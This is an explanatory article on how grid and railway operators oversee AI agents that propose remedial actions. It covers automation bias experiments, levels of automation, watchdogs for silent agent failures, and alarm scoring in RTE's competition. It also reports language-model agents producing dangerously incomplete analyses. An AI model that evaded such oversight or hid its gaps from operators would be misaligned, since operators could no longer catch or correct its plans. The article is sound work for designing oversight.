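# Human oversight of AI agents that recommend remedial actions in critical infrastructure: what operators must be able to do

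## What does an AI agent that recommends remedial actions do?

An AI agent that recommends remedial actions is software that monitors a network, such as a power grid or a railway, and works out measures that would bring the network back within its limits. It presents these measures as plans to the operator, the person on shift in the control room, who accepts, changes or refuses them. Human oversight means the arrangements that keep the operator in control of what the agent does. The network company runs the network and employs the operator. Examples are RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands for electricity, and the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and Deutsche Bahn for trains. Most published work on such agents concerns the high-voltage transmission grid.

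### What a grid operator watches

Electricity spreads over all the available lines according to the laws of physics, so operators cannot send it from a chosen power station to a chosen town. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three conditions that operators must maintain: the load on each line must stay below its thermal limit, voltage must stay within a safe range, and generation must match consumption. A line that carries too much power heats up and sags towards the ground. If the overload lasts, protection equipment disconnects the line. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and this can start a large blackout.

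A grid is congested when a line or other element carries more than its limit, or would do so after one failure. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 60 megawatts each. If one fails, the other has to carry 120, so the grid is already congested even though neither line is overloaded. This follows from the N-1 security rule, which requires the network to stay within limits after the loss of any single element.

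This rule is law in the European Union. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for running transmission grids, requires each network company to keep a list of possible failures and simulate them at least every 15 minutes. The results determine which state the grid is in. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would remain so after any failure on the list. In the alert state, the grid is still within its limits, but at least one listed failure would break a limit even after the operator had used the available remedies. The emergency state begins when a limit is broken.

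The definition of the normal state takes into account remedial actions that nobody has carried out yet. The two lines may go on carrying 60 megawatts each if, when one fails, the other can carry 120 for a short time and the operator has an action ready that would take effect within that time. A prepared plan is therefore part of the grid's security even if the failure never happens, and a faulty plan weakens that security before anyone carries it out.

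### The remedial actions

The regulation lists ten categories of remedial action, from changing the dates of planned maintenance to manually disconnecting consumers. Work on AI agents concentrates on three kinds of action.

A topology change reroutes power without changing generation. The simple form is switching a line off or on. The more powerful form is regrouping connections inside a substation, where lines, generators and consumers connect to one of (usually) two busbars, heavy conductors that serve as common junctions. When everything is connected together, the substation is a single node of the network. Regrouping the connections can split it into two nodes, which changes power flows far outside the substation. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares substations to routers for this reason.

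Redispatch means ordering power plants to change their output. In the example, a plant at the sending end of the two lines would produce 20 megawatts less and a plant at the receiving end 20 megawatts more. Curtailment means ordering a wind or solar farm to produce less than the weather allows.

Redispatch costs money because the plants have to be paid. Topology changes cost almost nothing because they use remotely controlled circuit breakers that the grid already has, many of which withstand tens of thousands of operations (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026, *Power Grid Topology Control*). However, switching may itself cause a failure or short circuit, and the European Commission's regulation requires network companies to weigh that risk.

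Railways and air traffic control also use remedial actions. A railway dispatcher responds to a delay or a broken signal by changing a train's speed, path or platform. An air traffic supervisor splits or merges sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage, so that no controller has more traffic than they can handle.

### Once through the loop

The agent first reads the network's flows, voltages, breaker positions and plant output, and usually forecasts as well. It then checks for problems, and in the example finds that losing one line would load the other to 120 percent of its limit. The agent assembles candidate actions, such as regrouping at an upstream substation or lowering a wind farm's output, and simulates each with a power-flow calculation, which works out how much every line would carry afterwards. It discards the many candidates that relieve one line but overload another.

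The agent shows the operator the remaining options as one or more plans with their expected effects. If the operator approves a plan, breakers are switched remotely, for example, or a power plant receives an instruction. The agent then reads the new state and repeats the process, because demand has changed in the meantime and the real effect may differ from the simulated one.

Without an agent, operators go through the same loop largely by hand. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues, all at RTE, describes highly trained engineers who think up possible solutions, try them in a simulation tool and rely mainly on experience to know which are worth trying. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes much the same process. An agent takes over the search and most of the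 simulating.

Researchers train and compare agents in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that moves a model grid forward in five-minute steps. RTE built it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which began in 2019 on an earlier simulator. Grid2Op has shaped the field, but it leaves out the step that matters most for oversight, because the agent's choice goes straight to the simulated grid without passing through an operator. The 2021 competition added alarms for an agent to warn that it might not cope, but a formula scored them and no person had to respond. The rules are also less strict than those of a real control room. As van der Sar and colleagues note, the simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and load, and its basic rules do not require N-1 security, although later competitions added an opponent that knocks out lines. A high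 score in Grid2Op is evidence that an agent can keep a model grid running alone, but little evidence of how well an operator would decide with that agent's help.

### Why the search is hard

The difficulty is in the substations. With two busbars, each of the $n$ elements at a substation can connect to either one, which gives $2^n$ arrangements. Half of these are mirror images of the other half. A few more are useless because they leave a generator or a consumer on a busbar with no line attached. If $m$ of the elements are not lines, the number of arrangements worth considering is

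$$2^{n-1} - (2^m - 1).$$

A substation with four lines, one generator and one consumer has 29 possible configurations. The number roughly doubles with each additional line, and a substation with seventeen elements has up to about 65,000.

Van der Sar and colleagues counted these actions for the standard test grids in Grid2Op:

| Test grid | Substation rearrangements | Line switchings |
|---|---|---|
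| 14 substations | 178 | 19 |
| 36 substations | 66,810 | 58 |
| 118 substations (2022 version) | 72,957 | 178 |

The number of possible actions rises sharply from the first grid to the second but barely changes from the second to the third, although the third has more than three times as many substations as the second. A few very large substations must account for nearly all of the actions. These counts include only single actions. Some problems need two in succession, and 72,957 choices at each step make over five billion pairs, each of which would need its own simulation. Redispatch adds quantities that can take any value within a range.

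No agent searches all the possible actions. Developers shorten the list beforehand, often drastically, using simulation or rules of thumb. The winner of the 2022 competition kept 2,000 actions, fewer than 3 percent of those on the 118-substation grid, and the runner-up kept 314. When an agent finds no plan, the operator therefore knows only that the shortlist contains none, and a better action may exist among those the developers removed.

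### Two kinds of agent

The agents in these competitions mostly use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. During training, the agent acts on the simulated grid many thousands of times and receives a numerical reward after each step, which might be higher, for example, when the lines are less heavily loaded. Training produces a policy, a neural network that takes in the state of the grid and ranks the possible actions almost instantly. This speed makes the method attractive, but the ranking comes without reasons, which is a drawback for anyone who has to approve the recommended action.

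In practice the policy is only one component of the agent. Most of the agents that van der Sar and colleagues survey stay idle until the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold, typically between 90 and 100 percent of its limit, and many simulate the policy's top candidates before picking one. The agents in second and third place in 2022 used no learning to choose actions; they simulated a fixed list and took the best. The runner-up's developers had also tried reinforcement learning but could not beat their brute-force search with it. The benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025) grades its tasks by how much of the full list of actions the agent has to handle.

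Other agents are built on language models, the kind of model that powers chatbots. The model receives a request in ordinary language, selects the calculations needed, runs them in conventional power-flow software and writes up the results. In *GridMind* (2025), every number has to come from such software. One of its agents simulates the loss of each grid element in turn and ranks the most critical ones. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a similar system, PFAgent, which also generates remedial actions and lets the user undo a step.

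The division of labour guards against invented figures, but the agent can still analyse the wrong question. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) compared four language-model agents on planning studies, which are less urgent than real-time operation. The models had trouble working out how to search for the most critical lines, and so missed one whose failure left the grid with no feasible operating point, a situation that often corresponds to a potential blackout. A broader sweep of possible failures would have found that line. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent that needed the fewest rounds of work, was one that failed to identify a critical failure. Such an answer can presumably be dangerously incomplete even when every figure in it is correct, and an operator who checks only the figures will not notice.

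### What is in use in 2026

Neither kind of agent is documented as part of the daily running of a transmission grid. The tool that has come closest is GridOptions, developed at TenneT. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. GridOptions suggests remedial actions for the hours ahead but does not carry them out, and it produces its plans with an optimisation method, not reinforcement learning or a language model. The same paper describes the use of such tools in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy".

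Reinforcement-learning agents are moving from research to pilot use. Much of the European work is part of AI4REALNET, a research project on power grids, railways and air traffic funded by the European Union and Switzerland. RTE, TenneT, SBB, Deutsche Bahn and the Portuguese air navigation company NAV Portugal helped define its scenarios. The project ends in March 2027. Its successor for the power grid is AINETUS, a set of open-source components that includes agents for topology changes and redispatch, uncertainty estimates and operator displays. By June 2026 the consortium had handed AINETUS to LF Energy, a foundation that hosts open-source energy software, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page lists RTE and TenneT among the contributors and puts the project at the "sandbox" stage, the foundation's label for young projects. The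 page describes intended uses but names no control room that runs the software.

Language-model agents are further from operational use. GridMind and PFAgent are research systems, and the published example of PFAgent uses a 14-node textbook grid.

Railways have more automation in service, though much of it is conventional optimisation. SBB's Rail Control System monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options, and Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. Learning agents for rescheduling are still mostly confined to simulation. Mussi and colleagues report that air traffic supervisors still decide on sectors without an integrated support tool.

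### Levels of automation

The same agent can have different powers, depending on what the network company lets it do with a plan. Four levels are enough to describe these powers for most purposes.

| Level | Who carries out the action | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator, with the usual controls | The agent does nothing |
| Action after consent | The agent, once the operator approves | The agent does nothing |
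| Action unless vetoed | The agent, when the time for objections runs out | The action goes ahead |
| Full automation | The agent | The action goes ahead; the operator can only revise it afterwards |

The first two levels keep a human in the loop, meaning that no plan takes effect until a person approves it. Mussi and colleagues call the second level "management by consent", and aviation researchers call the third "management by exception". The screen may look almost identical at the second and third levels, with the same plan and the same two buttons. But if the operator does not respond, perhaps because they are on the telephone, the plan is not carried out at the second level and goes ahead at the third.

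Failing to respond is also unsafe when the agent needs the operator's consent to act. The agent does nothing, the overload persists, and protection equipment eventually disconnects the line without human approval. Control rooms have used this fully automated protection for decades.

A ladder of this kind is a simplification. Leyli-abadi and colleagues instead describe three modes: full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI-based control. In joint decision-making, the person and the agent can each observe, decide and act independently, so each needs to know what the other is doing. No single level on the ladder describes this arrangement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also argue that the right level depends on the situation, so one control room could use several levels at once. For example, the agent might need an operator's consent for redispatch but reconnect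 a line automatically after a brief fault. How much automation to aim for is disputed. Marot and colleagues considered the scale used for urban railways, which runs from manual driving to unattended trains, and rejected its upper end as a goal for the grid. They argued that operators remain responsible and that people who only supervise lose their skills.

### From good intentions to requirements

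Nearly everyone who writes about these systems wants them to be transparent and to leave the human in control, but these goals are too vague to test. Engineers turn them into functional requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must do or let the operator do. For example, "The agent shall be transparent" could become "For every plan, the system shall display the load on each line after the action, and after the loss of any single line", which a tester can check by opening a plan. Non-functional requirements concern how well the system does its work, such as how reliably or how fast.

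Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify eight core functions for an AI-based decision system, among them reading the current context, anticipating events, learning from the operator and watching the AI's own behaviour for anomalies. Theirs is a description of the whole system. For the narrower matter of whether the person on shift is in control, five functions are decisive:

- **Call.** The agent must bring in the operator before the last time to decide, the latest moment at which a plan can start and still take effect.
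- **Inspect.** The operator must be able to check a plan, and what it rests on, before accepting it.
- **Choose.** The operator must have real alternatives, including a plan of his or her own and the option of doing nothing.
- **Limit.** The operator must be able to set bounds that the agent's plans cannot cross.
- **Interrupt.** The operator must be able to stop the agent, also when an action is already under way, and the network must be left in a safe condition.

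## Why is the operator's right to approve not enough?

An approve button gives the operator the final decision on every plan, but whether it protects the network depends on how people respond to finished plans from a mostly reliable machine. Psychologists studied such responses long before AI agents existed, and their results are discouraging enough that a network company should not count approval alone as a safeguard.

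### The case for a person in the decision

One reason to keep a human operator is accountability. If a plan goes wrong and a town loses power, somebody has to explain the decision to the regulator, the neighbouring network companies and the public, and nobody can hold software responsible. This is part of why Marot and colleagues rejected an unattended grid as a goal.

The operator also has information that the agent lacks. A repair crew may be working beside a line, or a big public event may make an outage in one district far worse than elsewhere. Mussi and colleagues mention storms, fires, protests and the Olympics among the events that can disrupt grid operation. For railways, they describe a workflow in which dispatchers check the AI's new timetable against information the AI did not have.

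An agent may also perform badly in a rare event that resembles none of the situations its developers could simulate or record for training. Mussi and colleagues credit people with adapting better to new situations, but Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on industrial process control, gave a less flattering reason why such cases fall to people. She observed that designers automate what they can specify and leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate, often with little thought about support. If she is right, operators get the hard cases because nobody could automate them, and that doesn't show that people handle them well.

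All this shows that the operator has something to contribute. It does not show that the operator will stop a bad plan. The chance that any given plan is bad and takes effect anyway is

$$P(\text{bad plan}) \times P(\text{approval} \mid \text{bad plan}).$$

Developers can work to make the agent recommend wrong actions less often. The approve button is a safeguard only if operators rarely approve wrong recommendations, and this has to be tested by experiment.

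### Approving what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a plan that uses a circuit breaker that another screen shows is out of service. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the agent did not report it, for example a voltage drop when the agent monitors only line loads.

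Operators understandably get into the habit of checking less, because the agent is usually right and most checks find nothing and take time from other work. When a wrong plan arrives, it looks like the right ones before it. Marot and colleagues distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and note that in ordinary situations the slow kind accepts what the fast kind suggests. Operators can presumably accept a recommendation on the screen as easily as they would their own intuition.

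In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The participants knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and the map were always right.

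Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events. Those with the aid missed 2.44, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations based on the variance Skitka reports. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, which puts the second factor in the formula at about 65 percent for these students. Only one participant followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

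Yet students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those without it. A company that judged the aid by average performance would have bought it and had no reason to notice the new errors.

The participants followed the aid even though they underrated it. They thought that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith does not explain the result. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

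Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second person made no measurable difference to either error. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, a prompt similar to the "Are you sure?" box in many computer programs, but this made no measurable difference either. Telling people that they must verify did not help significantly. Training that explained automation bias and the two errors it causes did reduce how often participants followed wrong instructions, from an average of 3.84 out of six after the usual training to 2.59. That is still more than four in ten, and the training did not reduce missed events.

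These were students doing a simple task in which some events lasted ten seconds. A grid operator has years of training, a simulation tool and often several minutes, so the 65 percent figure can't be assumed to hold in a control room. But expertise does not seem to eliminate the problem. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which pairs of professional pilots also showed the bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did check more and err less, but the researchers found that pattern only afterwards, so these pilots may have been more careful for other reasons. Either way, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that requiring operators to sign each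 plan will make them careful.

### Losing the picture, and then the skill

If the operator does notice that a plan is wrong, they have to find a better one, and the agent may have made that harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how, with examples from process plants and aircraft.

Operators who only monitor a system first lose awareness of the current situation. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and half-formed decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching must act without that picture if an overloaded line will disconnect in ten minutes.

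Watching a system does not keep the operator's understanding of it up to date. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge noted that making the operator write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

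Operators lose skill more slowly. People retrieve knowledge well if they use it often, and they learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the result. An operator who approves plans does little of either. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Grid operators are in a similar position today. Marot and colleagues say that operators know their own area of the grid in depth and can need months to learn another.

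Bainbridge points out that a company automates a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account than a person can, yet then asks a person to check it. An operator does not have time to repeat the hundreds of simulations behind a plan, and can only judge whether the plan looks acceptable. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A grid agent that clears each overload with another topology change might similarly conceal how few options are left.

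Later researchers tested part of this. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower with higher degrees of automation. Higher degrees of automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The contrast was strongest, at +0.68 and −0.90, where experimenters went from automation that analyses information to automation that selects actions. The −0.90 rests on only two experiments, so it is only a hint, but it is a worrying one for this field because an agent that recommends remedial actions is selecting actions.

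Most participants in those experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) found no such effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and coped no worse with failures. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the automated procedures supporting the crews kept working. They also objected that the awareness measure captured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference.

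The first objection seems decisive here. The nuclear experiment had encouraging results for a sound aid in a failing plant, and an agent that works as intended may well help an operator through a grid emergency. But the experiment does not show what the same crews would do with an aid that is wrong. Wickens and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies in real control rooms.

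### Refusing good advice

Operators can also trust an agent too little, a failure that gets less attention than trusting it too much. If an agent proposes a few plans that are useless, or that look wrong because the operator cannot see the reasoning, the operator may start to discount its advice and then stop reading it closely. A good plan may then go unused when it would have helped, and the company has paid for an agent that gives operators one more screen to monitor among many.

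Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also cites a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which people did worse with computer support than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work. Neither example includes error rates, but in both, people had formal authority over a machine and benefited little from the machine.

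*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides broader, though indirect, evidence. It pooled over 100 experimental studies and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). Working together brought gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better.

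When people can simply accept the AI's answer, someone who always did so would score as well as the AI. If they score lower, their changes and refusals must have done more harm than good, which automation bias cannot explain. Operators with the right to approve can therefore let bad plans through or block good ones, and telling them to be more sceptical would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

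Much of that evidence predates today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, based on the 171 results that allowed the comparison). More capable AI has evidently not eliminated the shortfall.

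In the newer analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI gave explanations. An approve button doesn't divide the task, since the operator is supposed to make the same decision again. Vaccaro and colleagues are cautious about these findings, which are correlations across very different experiments. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with human checks on only 30 papers at each stage. Participants hired through online task platforms benefited less than others, so professionals might do better than the average suggests.

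These numbers give some reason to remove the operator from routine congestion tasks where the agent scores higher. But a network company keeps a person in the control room for the few cases where the agent is badly wrong, rather than to raise average performance, and the experiments mostly measure ordinary tasks. This justifies keeping the operator only if they can still handle those few cases well, and skill loss weakens that ability.

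### Who takes the blame

So far, the approve button looks like a weak safeguard, and some critics think it does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined rules that let public bodies use algorithms only if a person oversees them. He concluded from the research that people cannot provide the protection these rules assume. He also argued that the rules create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage their algorithms do.

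The same argument applies to a control room where an agent makes too many mistakes to run alone. The network company requires the operator to approve each plan, counts that step as a protective barrier in its risk assessment, and puts the agent into service on that basis. If operators in fact approve most of the bad plans, the company is running an agent it would have rejected had it known how little protection the approval step provides.

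The other half of the criticism is that, after an accident, a person can be held responsible even if they had little control over what the system did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found this by studying well-known accidents with complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She calls that person's position the moral crumple zone. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

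An operator with three equipment alarms open might have four minutes to decide on a plan that changes connections in two substations. They approve it, a line disconnects and part of a city loses power. The log records a name and a time. The vendor can point out that a person accepted the plan, and the company can point out that its procedure required approval. Both statements are true. Accountability was the first reason for keeping a person in the decision, but here the approval lets everyone else avoid it and leaves the blame with the operator, who had no way to check the plan in four minutes.

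Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that the critics describe nominal oversight, where a person has the authority to refuse and nothing else. The critics' evidence does not show that oversight fails when the operator is consulted in time, can test the plan and has an alternative available. Some of the experiments support the defenders, because training reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed, and people added value where they knew more than the AI.

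The reply is right as far as it goes, but it depends on systems that somebody still has to build and test. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing had the expected benefits when it controlled single components, but not when it carried out procedures, which is closer to what an agent does. Mussi and colleagues note that rules such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require human oversight, although how feasible it is remains an open question. The burden of proof should therefore be on the company that wants credit for having a person in the loop.

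In some cases, no tool will make oversight work. Bainbridge wrote that failures which unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### What each function has to prevent

The five functions from the previous section (call, inspect, choose, limit and interrupt) are answers to these failures.

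The agent has to call the operator because nobody can stay attentive to a quiet screen for hours, or take over well without understanding the situation. It has to call early enough for the operator to understand the problem and act on it, not just to press a button.

Inspection protects against approving a bad plan. Skitka's participants had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed the aid, so having the evidence in the control room is not enough. The operator must be able to test the plan, in the minutes available, against information that does not come from the agent's reasoning. Inspection also helps prevent needless refusals. Bainbridge argued that the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods are technically more efficient, so that an operator who disagrees can trace where the disagreement begins.

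When an agent presents a single plan to approve or reject, the operator no longer does the work of choosing between plans. Offering real alternatives restores some of that work, along with some of the practice that maintains the operator's skill. It also gives operators other options to consider if they doubt the plan the agent recommends. Some researchers propose that the AI give evidence for and against each option without recommending any, an approach known as evaluative AI.

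Operators can set limits based on information the agent lacks. An operator who knows that a crew is working beside a line could reject every plan that involves that line, but would have to spot the conflict each time, including at four in the morning. A limit, once set, still applies when the operator's attention lapses. It also keeps the agent from repeatedly proposing unusable plans, which would reduce the operator's trust in the usable ones.

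Operators also need to be able to interrupt a plan, because some errors appear only after approval. A plan may have several steps, and the forecast it relies on may prove wrong after the first. An operator who cannot stop the remaining steps is responsible for actions they no longer control, a situation Elish warned about.

Some failures get past all five. If the agent overlooks a problem, it will not call anyone or produce a plan to inspect, so the control room still needs equipment alarms that do not depend on the agent. Choosing between the agent's plans a few times a week also will not keep an operator fit to run the grid without them. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is not feasible, regular practice on a simulator. She expected the most successful automation to need the largest training budget, because its operators would have the fewest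 chances to learn on the job.

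## When must the agent call the operator?

An agent saves its operator little work if someone has to watch it all the time, so most designs let it run on its own and call the operator when it needs help. This call is an agent alarm, which the agent raises when it judges that it may be unable to handle what is coming. The same operator also receives equipment alarms, which report events that have already happened in the network, such as a breaker opening.

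An operator who is called too often learns that most calls are unnecessary and starts to ignore them. Calling too rarely leaves the operator to face the hard cases without having followed what led up to them. No setting avoids both errors, because the agent cannot predict with certainty whether it can handle a situation. The network company has to decide how many unnecessary calls it will accept to avoid missing a necessary one.

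### How many alarms a person can handle

The best-known limits on how often to alert an operator come from alarm standards for refineries and chemical plants. The British guide EEMUA 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 treat about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable over the long run, and about two every ten minutes as the most a person can manage. Under ISA-18.2, more than ten alarms within ten minutes is an alarm flood.

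Electricity control rooms can far exceed that. *Building smarter grids with AI* (Bessa, 2025) reports that systems at E-REDES, a Portuguese company that runs local distribution grids, produce up to 200 alarm messages a minute. Only about 10 percent of 8,631,091 past records were relevant. Ten minutes at the peak rate would bring 2,000 messages, or 200 times the flood threshold. If only one in ten mattered, the operator would still face 20 times the threshold. The comparison is rough because the standards count only alarms that need a response, while a log also records routine events.

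An agent's alarm could easily get lost in such a burst. It is also likely to arrive during one, since the storm that knocks out several lines also puts the network into states the agent handles badly. Bessa describes one remedy, a neural network that condenses the stream of breaker and relay messages into a short diagnosis, such as a fault on the line between two particular switches. With fewer equipment messages, operators would notice the agent's alarm more easily.

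### When silence means a fault

An absence of alarms can mean that all is well or that the alarm system has stopped working. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint US-Canadian task force investigating it found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed shortly after 2:14 p.m. without alerting the operators. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines went out of service. The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that their grid was in order, even when people outside the control room phoned about problems.

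Those operators had at least learned to run the grid by hand. Someone who relies on an agent to call has even more reason to assume that silence means all is well. Something other than the failed software must therefore alert the operator when the alarm function fails. Engineers use a watchdog for this, a separate program that sounds an alarm if the agent stops sending it a signal every few seconds. The signal has to show that the agent is still reading fresh data and can still reach the operator's screen, because a program can keep reporting that it is running while it analyses measurements that are an hour old.

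### Attention as a budget

The 2021 edition of RTE's competition Learning to Run a Power Network tried to quantify the burden of calling the operator. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and results. The agents ran about a third of the 118-substation test grid through 24 scenarios of one week each. An opponent program disconnected one of ten lines at random times, about once a day, for two to eight hours. At any five-minute step, an agent could raise an alarm and name which of three regions was in danger.

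Each alarm drew on an attention budget, a number that stands for how many more times the agent may call. If $\alpha_t$ is the budget at step $t$, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, and recovering enough for one alarm takes 16 hours. The budget is capped at three, and the agent cannot raise an alarm when it is below one. *generate sample*, a script that produces example data with Grid2Op, uses the same settings and starts the budget at 2. From there, an agent could raise at most twelve alarms in a week.

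Under the industrial standards, an acceptable total is one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The competition allowed the agent about a hundredth of that, which seems about right because the operator must also handle all the equipment alarms.

The budget limited how often the agent could call the operator, and an alarm counted only if the blackout followed 10 to 60 minutes later. The designers reasoned that an operator could not study the problem in less than ten minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead was too vague to be useful. They set 35 minutes as the ideal and said that later competitions might change it.

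The paper reports no experiment with operators to support any of these numbers. The window is also counted back from the blackout, whereas a control room would have to count back from the deadline for a decision. If a power plant needs 20 minutes to change its output, a warning 15 minutes before the blackout comes too late for redispatch, although it would have counted as valid in the competition.

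### Scoring an alarm

An agent that got through the week without a blackout received the full 100 alarm points. One that suffered a blackout without a valid alarm received −200. For a blackout with a valid alarm, Marot and colleagues print a formula in which the score falls in a straight line as the alarm moves away from the ideal time. Their own table of results does not fit it. All nine valid alarms in the table fit a squared version,

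$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{d - 35}{25}\right)^2\right) \times F,$$

where $d$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. The region factor $F$ is 1 for the right region and otherwise 0.67, or two thirds.

An alarm raised 20 minutes ahead that names the wrong region is 15 minutes off the ideal. Squaring 15/25 gives 0.36, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.36) × 2/3 = 42.7, which matches the table. The straight-line formula would give 26.7. The code for a training reward in Grid2Op also squares the deviation, but it halves the score for a wrong region instead of reducing it by a third.

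The same code treats an alarm exactly at the edge of the window as no alarm, which matters a great deal. The two best agents, entered as Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each had eight blackouts. The table below sorts all sixteen blackouts by the time of the agent's best alarm.

| Best alarm, minutes before blackout | Score, right region | Score, otherwise | Blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | −200 | −200 | 1 |
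| 45 | 84 | 56 | 2 |
| 40 | 96 | 64 | 2 |
| 35 | 100 | 66.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 64 | 42.7 | 2 |
| 15 | 36 | 24 | 1 |
| 10 | −200 | −200 | 6 |

Xd_silly gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina before four of its eight. Both agents raised an alarm before every blackout, but seven of the alarms didn't count as valid. Six of those came exactly ten minutes ahead, which was just too late, and the seventh came 75 minutes ahead. If the designers had set the minimum lead time at five minutes, 15 of the 16 alarms would have counted. A statement that an agent "warned in 63 percent of cases" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the required lead time.

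Only one of the nine valid alarms earned full credit for the region. The other eight gave the wrong region or, if the competition followed the Grid2Op code here too, more than one region. A random guess among the three regions would have been right about three times in nine. An operator who trusted the location would usually have started looking in the wrong place or with little guidance.

### What the best agents did differently

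The final score gave 70 percent weight to operation, measured by the cost of running the grid, and 30 percent to alarms. On the leaderboard in the preprint by Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), Xd_silly scored 59.80 for operation and 51.94 for alarms, for a final score of 57.45. SupremaciaChina scored 54.69 and 31.17, for a final score of 47.63. Xd_silly led by about 5 points on operation and 21 on alarms.

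Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the most promising ones. It raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve the overload, and waited at least three steps before raising another. SupremaciaChina looked for a good action one step at a time. Its alarms depended partly on rules that checked for overloads and disconnected lines, and partly on a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be. The model could trigger an alarm when its estimate was above 70 percent.

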